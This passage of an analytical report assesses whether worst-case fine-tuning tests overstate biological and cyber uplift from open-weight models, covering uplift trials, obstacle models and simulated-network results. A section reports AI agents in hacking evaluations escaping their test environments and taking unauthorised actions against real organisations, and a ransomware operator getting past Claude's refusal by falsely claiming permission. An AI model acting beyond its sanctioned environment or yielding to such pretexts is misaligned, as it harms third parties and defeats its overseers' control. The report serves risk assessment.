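A small trial by Reflection AI, which releases open-weight models, shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about uplift when no comparison group works without a model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of its model Beam against Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They could use only their assigned model and did no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

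The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without this person, that group's average would have been about 1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, and it used the trial as one input when it assessed the risk of releasing Beam. But no group worked without a model, so the trial can only show which model helped more, not how much either one helped.

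The zeros give the conclusion some support. Scores apparently could not go below zero, so the 17 people who scored zero with a model could not have scored lower without one, and this grading could detect no uplift for them. The person who scored 56 is harder to interpret. They may have done as well with a search engine, or Kimi K3 may have helped someone with no relevant education make substantial progress in five hours. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters because rare successes are what a developer worried about catastrophic misuse most needs to understand.

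Refusals may also have affected the scores. The report does not say that Reflection AI removed them for the trial. On *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Beam refused about 65% of the high-risk prompts and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Some participants may therefore have scored zero because the model refused to help rather than because it was unable to. An attacker who downloaded either model could remove the refusals before using it.

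Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

### How far the results apply to a maliciously fine-tuned model

None of these three trials used a model fine-tuned for harm. Hong and colleagues, citing OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, warn that their findings "may not be appropriate" as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their reasons are that newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors, novices will probably get better at using AI, and someone could build tools that make a model easier to use or connect it to laboratory equipment. The participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, while a real attacker could do both.

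The warning applies less strongly to gpt-oss. Participants with access to models had o3, which matched the tuned gpt-oss, and for about the last two weeks they also had GPT-5. Most uploaded photographs, which gpt-oss cannot process. The tasks were harmless, so refusals probably did not hinder them much. A novice with the tuned gpt-oss would therefore probably have done no better in this laboratory than these participants did. Yet the tuned model far outscored experts on OpenAI's written questions about biological threats. For models of that generation, the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate how much the models would help a novice in practice.

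This evidence is much weaker for the models that people can download now. In the computer-based study, the models alone averaged 41.1% on the test of work with dangerous pathogens. Reflection AI ran a July 2026 release of that test on 13 open-weight models, and all scored between 48% and 61%. The questions may have changed between versions, but today's open-weight models are probably at least as good on this kind of test as the closed models in both studies. The scores alone don't show whether novices would also do better in the laboratory.

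The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a single project. The success rates therefore do not show how many novices could do the whole job. The effect on the estimate of uplift is less clear, because a model might also help with the parts that the trial left out.

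A trial of the worst case would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the released model and one with the maliciously fine-tuned version. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the fine-tuning helps a person, which no benchmark can measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations in biology and chemistry, notes that testing a model's maximum performance may require giving participants a version without safeguards. It also reports that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and that most of the specialists interviewed for it thought participants should have training or experience with AI tools.

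New models also came out during both the laboratory trial and the computer-based study. The researchers let participants use them, which is realistic but makes it harder to say which model produced the result. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears.

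*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot trial with staff who had no laboratory experience, argues that such trials should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of aiming for a statistical verdict. Such detail can reveal, for example, that cloning held back both groups in the larger trial, a finding that is arguably more useful than the comparison of four successes with five. But a developer deciding whether a model is above a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, and only a trial with enough people can measure that.

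Such trials are expensive and slow, and ethical limits restrict what researchers can ask novices to do. *BioTIER* concludes that they cannot replace tests of the model itself, and Righetti notes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release cycles. OpenAI released gpt-oss while participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were still working in the laboratory, and the team published its results six months later.

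## Materials, hands-on skill and other obstacles outside the model

A novice with good advice from a model can still fail because they can't get the materials, lack the skill to use them, or give up. No test of the model measures these obstacles, and people who think worst-case fine-tuning tests overstate risk often point to them. But an obstacle can affect the estimate in two ways. It can make an attack unlikely while the model still raises its probability by the same proportion, or it can make the model's help worthless.

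### From information to an attack

Steph Guerra of RAND describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra sees technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole path.

Some suppliers of materials check what customers order and who they are. Production takes equipment, and it also takes hands-on practice because living organisms react to small differences in handling. Testing takes time and can attract attention. Each stage needs different skills that one person rarely has, so a team has to organise its work while hiding it. Someone also has to want to do this more than any easier alternative.

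### What past weapons programmes ran into

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases much of her objection to threat assessments on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s with some of the country's best virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with weapons scientists from another facility training them. Veterans of the American programme, which started without such help, told her it took about two decades to reach the same point.

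One researcher, whose estimates Righetti (2025) cites in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, believes that only the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that their success was limited. Money was not the main constraint. She estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion and the United States $700 million. Iraq spent about $80 million and South Africa about $30 million, and both achieved much less.

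The Soviet anthrax weapon is the clearest example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* of how little written instructions can achieve. The paper reports that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, yet took five years to produce it. The designers had to come and work beside the plant's staff. Adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

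Secrecy makes such learning harder because people who must hide their work cannot freely compare notes or ask outsiders for help. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that management and working relationships can decide whether a programme succeeds, and that small programmes such as Aum Shinrikyo's faced the same constraints as large ones.

This history is strong evidence that not everyone with a recipe can build a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about what a lone attacker could do today. Armies wanted weapons they could mass-produce, store and rely on, while someone who wanted only to cause harm might accept much less. The programmes also ended before modern laboratory tools existed, and there is no record of a terrorist group trying with a capable AI model.

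### Two ways to combine the obstacles

Suppose an attack takes four independent steps, and an attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting the right information and chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at the other three. The chance of completing all four is their product:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a model raises the first chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the product rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. The attack is still very unlikely, but it is 1.4 times as likely as before. The ratio would be the same if the other steps were easy, so obstacles there lower the absolute risk without changing the relative uplift.

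Now suppose that the weakest step alone sets the outcome. The chance of success is then 0.1, and raising the first step from 0.5 to 0.7 does not change it. If biological attacks work this way, a model could become much better at giving information without adding any risk, and a test that measured the improvement would badly overstate the danger.

The Stepnogorsk case resembles the weakest-step model. The plant already had instructions, so better ones would probably have made little difference until the designers arrived. Similarly, in the laboratory trial with novices, molecular cloning stopped most people in both groups, whatever else they could do.

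Other obstacles fit the multiplying model more closely. Whether the police notice a plot or a supplier turns down an order depends only partly on how well the attacker understands biology. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred the "swiss cheese" picture, in which each layer of defence has holes and an attacker must get through every layer. They rejected the idea of a single hard step that blocks every attempt.

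### When the same people pass every step

The multiplying model becomes the weakest-step model when the necessary abilities overlap completely. Imagine 100 would-be attackers, of whom 50 can find the information and 10 can do the laboratory work. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 5 people have both. If everyone who can do the laboratory work can also find the information, 10 people have both. If an AI model raises the number who can find the information to 70, the number with both abilities rises from 5 to 7 in the first case but stays at 10 in the second.

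Knowledge and hands-on skill are partly correlated. A trained virologist is more likely than a beginner both to know the literature and to keep cells alive, so the people who learn something new from a model tend to be those least able to do the rest of the work. Multiplying the average chances of clearing each obstacle therefore exaggerates how much information alone adds.

A benchmark that measures each skill separately can also understate the risk if a model helps the same person with several steps. In the four-step example, raising the first chance to 0.7 and one of the 0.1 chances to 0.2 makes success 2.8 times as likely, but the benchmark would show two moderate gains.

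### When attackers can try again

The total risk also depends on the number of attempts. If 100 attackers each have a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If each has a 0.0014 chance, it is about 13%. The ratio between the two risks is nearly the same for the group as for one attacker, but the difference grows from 0.04 percentage points to 3.6.

A single attacker can also repeat a step. Someone with a 10% chance of success at a laboratory task would have an 88% chance after 20 tries, if the tries were independent and no failure alerted the police. The tries are often not independent, because a person who misunderstands the task will fail in the same way every time. A model that points out the mistake can therefore help more than its effect on a single try suggests, because it also raises the chance of success on later tries.

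Most attackers may give up before they succeed. The specialists and forecasters Righetti surveyed expected about 35% of lone attackers with this aim to keep working for three months, and only about 1% for two years. Case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes suggest that more would persist, 46% to 58% for three months and 5% to 25% for two years. By either estimate, most would stop long before the five years that the Soviet virologists needed.

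### An estimate that multiplies the obstacles

Righetti uses the multiplying model to estimate risk from test results. He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as killing more than 10,000 people. His estimate is the product of six quantities: how many people have the education and money, how many of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would also overcome practical obstacles such as screening and the police, how many try in a given year, how often a release becomes an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic kills.

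He then imagines AI systems that coach people in the laboratory and help them plan. The table shows his central values before and after.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

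In this scenario, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Righetti estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, which he says would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. So even when obstacles keep an attack unlikely, the added risk can still be too large to ignore.

The estimate is very uncertain. Its 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after, overlap. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% before and 0.6% after. The scenario is also more pessimistic than the evidence on mid-2025 models. It assumes that AI enables another 10% of graduates to make a virus, whereas the laboratory trial's results were hard to reconcile with a gain above about 7 percentage points on easier tasks.

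At the central values, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the baseline risk but less than a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario, because the much larger group of graduates then contributes more than they do. Motive also matters, since the risk would rise about fivefold instead of about eightfold if people without doctorates were no more likely to try than before.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift for novices with roughly a doubling of outbreak risk, from a median forecast of 0.3% to 0.7% for 2028. This gives a rough indication of how they think novices' laboratory skill affects the risk. If the risk were proportional to that skill, it should also have risen fivefold, and if some other step set the limit, it should not have changed.

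One explanation is that the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and novices using chatbots have little effect on accidents at professional laboratories. If a third of the 0.3% came from people whose chances rise with those of novices, a fivefold gain would bring the total to exactly 0.7%. A tenfold gain would bring it to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3%. The fit may be a coincidence, since these are medians of varied opinions, but the forecasters seem more likely to have multiplied part of the risk than to have assumed that a single step blocks everything.

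### Whether a model can explain hands-on skill

The weakest-step model is most plausible if the weakest step is tacit knowledge that no AI model can supply. Brent and McKelvey argue that AI models can supply it, because tacit knowledge breaks down into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why something failed, and a model can give guidance on each. They also held conversations with three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

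Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Breivik, a Norwegian bomb-maker with no formal scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, summarises their account of how he learned from the internet, made choices his sources left open, and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

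Ouagrham-Gormley replies that explaining a skill to someone does not give them the skill. In the Hear This Idea interview, she mentions biologists who can see that their cells are doing well but can't describe what they are seeing. Humidity, water acidity and other conditions also vary between laboratories, so even correct instructions need adjusting on the spot. Skill with one agent does not carry over well to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to an apparently easier one largely has to start again.

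Breivik's case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill from written sources and practice, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that such skill requires apprenticeship. But he did it without an AI model, so his case provides little evidence of how much a model adds. Brent and McKelvey also chose a successful case, and the number of people who tried something similar and gave up is unknown.

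Conversations with models show only what the models can put into words, and in the laboratory trial such advice helped novices modestly at most. But many people in the trial's internet-only group also learned to grow cells, so tacit knowledge seems to be a real obstacle that people can partly overcome. This fits the multiplying model better than the weakest-step model, at least for routine laboratory work. For large-scale production and weaponisation, Ouagrham-Gormley's history is still the best evidence, and it fits the weakest-step model better.

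### Laboratories for hire and automated tools

An attacker who lacks hands-on skill might have someone or something else do the work. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* notes that some people worry about automated "cloud laboratories", which carry out experiments for remote customers. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. The study by Liu and colleagues was a small step in this direction, as its robot followed an AI-written program to assemble harmless DNA.

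Vogel thinks that AI-aided weapons development remains a distant possibility, and earlier predictions of this kind give some reason to be cautious about new ones. A 2003 article said that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". Eleven years later, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* called it a myth that amateur biology would offer terrorists the knowledge and tools they needed. Ouagrham-Gormley lists a series of technologies since the 1980s that people expected to make expertise unnecessary.

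Earlier predictions were premature, but that doesn't show that the next one is wrong, and none of the earlier technologies could answer questions. A better reason for doubt is that a laboratory for hire has staff, records and a reputation to protect. An attacker who uses one doesn't need the skill to do the work but has to gain the laboratory's trust. Whether that is easier than doing the work depends on how carefully the laboratory checks its customers.

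### Whether help creates new attackers

Both simple models treat the number of people who attempt an attack as fixed. Righetti points out that it may depend on how likely they think they are to succeed. Someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If an AI model makes an attack look feasible, it could attract people who would otherwise have done nothing, or done something less harmful. A confident but mistaken answer could also encourage someone to try.

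The usual reply is that extremely few people want to cause an epidemic, for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Most terrorists want attention for a cause and do not try to kill as many people as possible. Simpler methods serve them better, and a contagious disease could kill the people they claim to represent. Righetti also cites research finding that the Covid-19 pandemic did not noticeably increase ISIS's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons.

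These arguments are stronger for organised groups than for isolated individuals, who may have no community to protect. There is also very little data on motive. For the poison ricin, public records imply about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. An error that large in the estimate of motive would matter more than most differences between models.

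### DNA synthesis screening and other controls

One policy obstacle is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening matters for open-weight models because it works no matter where the attacker got the advice. But according to Righetti, some companies do not screen at all, which is one reason he rates materials as a smaller obstacle than laboratory work.

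In the four-step example, suppose the 0.2 is the chance of obtaining materials and better screening cuts it to 0.05. The chance of success falls from 0.001 to 0.00025 without the model and from 0.0014 to 0.00035 with it. The model's benchmark scores are unchanged and it still makes success 1.4 times as likely, but the risk it adds is only a quarter of what it was.

Models can also weaken the controls on materials. The AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested were better than biologists at disguising DNA from screening software. If an attacker's model can do that, the difficulty of getting materials depends on the model, and a calculation that holds that difficulty fixed will understate the uplift.

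Other controls affect the later stages. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force secret programmes to combine equipment that comes from different sources and may not work together, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. Even the threat of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks. The approach of Guerra's team at RAND combines controls on information and materials with early detection of misuse and a rapid response that would deter attackers. Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that most dangerous thresholds have "not yet been crossed".

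Specialists expect such controls to make a large difference. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same research, the forecasts fell almost to the baseline when the experts assumed measures that included mandatory synthesis screening and safeguards on the models.

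The same capabilities could therefore mean a risk of 1.5% or about 0.3%. The lower figure is too optimistic for an open-weight model because it assumes safeguards that users can remove. Screening and other outside controls would have to provide more of the protection, and the combined forecast doesn't show how much they could reduce the risk on their own.

A developer that relies on these controls is also predicting that they will last. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but the danger they pose depends on how many suppliers screen their orders now and on what other tools people can combine with the model. The relevant obstacles are therefore those likely to remain for as long as people use the model.

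## Whether the argument holds for cyberattacks

An attacker who works entirely on computers needs no pathogen, laboratory or hands-on lab skills, and so avoids most of the physical obstacles that can stop a biological attack. For cyberattacks, the claim that worst-case tests overstate risk therefore has to depend on the differences between a hacking exercise and a real operation.

Capture-the-flag exercises differ considerably from real attacks. The puzzles always have a solution, whereas a real system may have no flaw that the attacker can find. Usually nobody defends the exercise, and a clumsy attempt has no consequences. But hacking tests are more realistic than most biology tests in one respect, because the AI agent does the work itself instead of giving advice that a person would still have to carry out. The agent also finds out within seconds or minutes whether a step has worked.

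Cyberattacks also involve a different kind of attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, most of whom could not do the fine-tuning themselves. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and operate on a larger scale. These attackers are much more likely to have the people and money to fine-tune a model, so the argument that real attackers could not match the evaluators is weaker for cyberattacks.

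### What fine-tuning did for gpt-oss

The fine-tuned gpt-oss improved by less than the margin of error on professional hacking puzzles. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints, though OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. OpenAI had no human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to complete all five networks and most of the puzzles.

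Even after training with a web browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in how it worked, such as misreading tool output and making too little use of the hints.

The tuned model's score rose so little that the test could not have overstated the gain by much. If familiarity with the puzzles inflated the score, it added a few points at most, and the model still scored below o3. The low score is also more informative than a high one would have been. Wallace and colleagues say good results in these exercises would not guarantee that a model had reached the High level, but poor results strongly suggest it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks alone. The simulated networks were simpler than those of real companies, so a model that could not complete them was unlikely to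 manage a long attack on a real company without help.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also run a model many times and keep the one attempt that works. Researchers use pass@k to mean the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, so Wallace and colleagues added a term, α:

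pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. The smaller α is, the less each further attempt adds to the chance of at least one success. If p is 5%, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time when α is 1, but only 40% of the time when α is 0.5.

Wallace and colleagues used a curve of this kind to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges, about thirty times the 12 attempts that their reported puzzle scores appear to allow. The estimate is rough. According to a chart caption in the same paper, the model would need hundreds of attempts to reach only 50%. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, but it may be unable to solve some of them in any number of attempts.

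Whether 367 attempts would deter an attacker depends on where they are working. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can check on their own machine whether a flaw is real, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker may be able to make this many attempts in private, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unseen on a live system. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making all 367 unnoticed would be about 2.5%.

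A score from a test that allows many attempts is a fair guide to what the model could do offline, but it exaggerates what the model could do in a stealthy break-in. However, an attacker who finds a flaw offline may need only a few attempts to use it on a live system.

### Longer simulated attacks in 2026

The gpt-oss results are for a model from August 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. The best public record of this comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

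In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

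Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The rise from none to several is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as it happened with more than one model.

AISI says its results might be too low because performance was still improving when the models reached the limit on how much text they could process, and because it used fairly simple software to run them in its shorter tasks. But the networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They contained known weaknesses and had no active defenders, the models began with access to the network, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would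 succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now developing networks with active defences, which would directly test the main remaining part of the overstatement argument.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

These models were closed, so attackers cannot download them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

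That same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. The technology news site TechInformed reported that the model completed "The Last Ones" in one of 10 attempts.

| Model | Weights | Result on "The Last Ones" | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | No complete attacks, 16 steps on average | April |
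| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 of 10 complete, 22 steps on average | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 complete | May |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 complete | May |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled | July |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 complete | July |

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, even at a rate of one success in ten. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, 13 of them would give about a 75% chance of at least one complete attack. Repetition is also cheap. AISI put the price of a full-length run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 367 runs of the cheaper model would cost only about $440. However, Kimi K3's true rate could be far below 10%, and defenders on a live network might notice long before the thirteenth attempt.

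Other tests show a wider gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly worse than the newest closed models, both on the simulated network and at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). On the exploit test, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in the company's hardest set.

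A lag measured in months can also mislead. It is the time since a closed model reached the same level, so it can shrink while the difference in ability grows. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

The evaluators did not maliciously fine-tune GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI says it made no special effort to draw out their best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Fine-tuning did little for gpt-oss, but it may do more for newer models. gpt-oss failed mainly because it worked badly as an agent. A model without this weakness might gain more from specialised training, because a larger share of its failures would come from a lack of hacking skill. AISI could not tell whether the open models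 stalled because they worked badly as agents or because they lacked hacking skill. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that researchers are also getting better at using open-weight models to find software flaws.

For cybersecurity, the choice of starting model has so far mattered much more than the fine-tuning. Less than a year after gpt-oss failed to complete attacks on OpenAI's short simulated networks, an open-weight model completed a simulated attack of 32 steps. A developer that measured only the gain from malicious fine-tuning would have missed most of that improvement.

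### When agents under test reached real systems

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and AISI disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real targets. The incidents were unplanned, but they are some of the only public evidence of how performance in hacking tests carries over to real targets.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model, never meant for release, was responsible for most of the activity. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were getting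 out of their test environments.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic says the models used only basic techniques, and that the two organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed anything.

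In AISI's own incident, AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. These attempts, by contrast, were unsuccessful and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer.

These incidents refute the strongest form of the claim, that success in an exercise is no evidence of what a model can do to real systems. They can't show how often a model that succeeds in an exercise would also succeed against a real system. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are not a success rate, since most of the other runs never came near a real target. The organisations in Anthropic's cases were also vulnerable to basic techniques, so those cases are weak evidence about well-defended networks. The intrusion at Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because a technology company that hosts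 other people's software is presumably a harder target than most.

All the models that OpenAI and Anthropic named as responsible were closed. Anthropic's models lacked the monitoring and filters that it adds for customers but still had their safety training. An attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model faces even fewer restrictions. Open models might still be less dangerous if they are less capable, and OpenAI's research model was probably well ahead of anything people could download. But one of Anthropic's models was Claude Opus 4.7, only one version after Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 had matched on AISI's short tasks. An open-weight model could plausibly already do what Opus 4.7 did, though GLM-5.2 was weaker on long attacks and nobody has run the comparison.

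Open-weight models also helped the defence. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate the intrusion because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work. An estimate of a model's maximum capability does not include this kind of benefit.

### Attacks by criminals

Criminals used AI agents in several real intrusions in 2026, and the most clearly identified models were closed. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 while breaking into six organisations. Claude helped pick out the most valuable data but made mistakes, and a firewall at an Australian utility became unreachable after Claude changed the settings. At one victim, Claude refused to continue until the operator claimed to have permission. The closed model's safeguards did not stop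 this attacker, so the attacker had little need for an uncensored model.

In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described a larger operation against an estimated 62 organisations. Commercial models, reached through a hosting service, carried out each step after a person approved it. According to the operators' logs, the operation had mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

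Investigators often cannot identify the model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, concludes that an AI agent probably did part of the work in an attack on British schools. Baciu could not establish which model it was or whether it ran on the attacker's own machine. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports the same difficulty with malware that an AI model had probably written. The malware's quality suggested a less advanced model, which could have been open or closed.

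None of these investigators tied an attack to a maliciously fine-tuned open-weight model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because nobody can monitor a model on private hardware. Several of the known cases were discovered only because the attackers had left their servers open to the internet.

The cases are more informative about what attackers need. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an operator who tried many things with an AI agent and mostly failed. The successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that carried out an extortion attack from start to finish, but against neglected systems with years-old weaknesses. Sysdig, the security firm that investigated, points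 out that agents let attackers try every old weakness on every exposed system at almost no cost.

Attackers like these are unlikely to be deterred by 367 failures, because they can spread their attempts over thousands of organisations and don't mind which one they get into. High scores on simulated networks probably overstate the danger to a well-defended company that an attacker has singled out. But the simulated networks may be no easier to break into than the real networks of the many organisations with old software and reused passwords.

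## Comparison with models already available, and the effect on release decisions

Measuring the marginal risk of a release requires a fair comparison with the other models attackers could use, and OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss was uneven.

### Untuned rivals

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of the rival open-weight models, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge means "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". So the comparison can overstate the risk that gpt-oss added, even if the scores for gpt-oss are accurate.

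Suppose a tuned model scores 62 on a biology test and the best untuned rival scores 58. The new model seems to add 4 points. If the same tuning would raise the rival's score to 61, the gap would shrink to 1 point. If it would raise the rival's score to 64, releasing the new model would add nothing on this test.

OpenAI's scores give a rough idea of how large this effect was. If tuning raises two models' scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. The table applies this assumption to three of OpenAI's benchmarks, using the same approximate chart values as before.

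| Benchmark | Best untuned rival | Lead of tuned gpt-oss, in points | Lead of released gpt-oss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Kimi K2 | 1.1 | −6.6 |
| ProtocolQA | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.3 | 4.6 |

On Tacit Knowledge, the even comparison turns a narrow lead into a clear deficit. Kimi K2 might gain less from tuning than gpt-oss did, though, because it started from a higher score. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss leads either way, and Wallace and colleagues report that even the released version was significantly better than its rivals. Uneven tuning therefore seems to have exaggerated the advantage of gpt-oss without creating all of it. (This method doesn't work for Gryphon Free Response, because the released gpt-oss refused to answer.)

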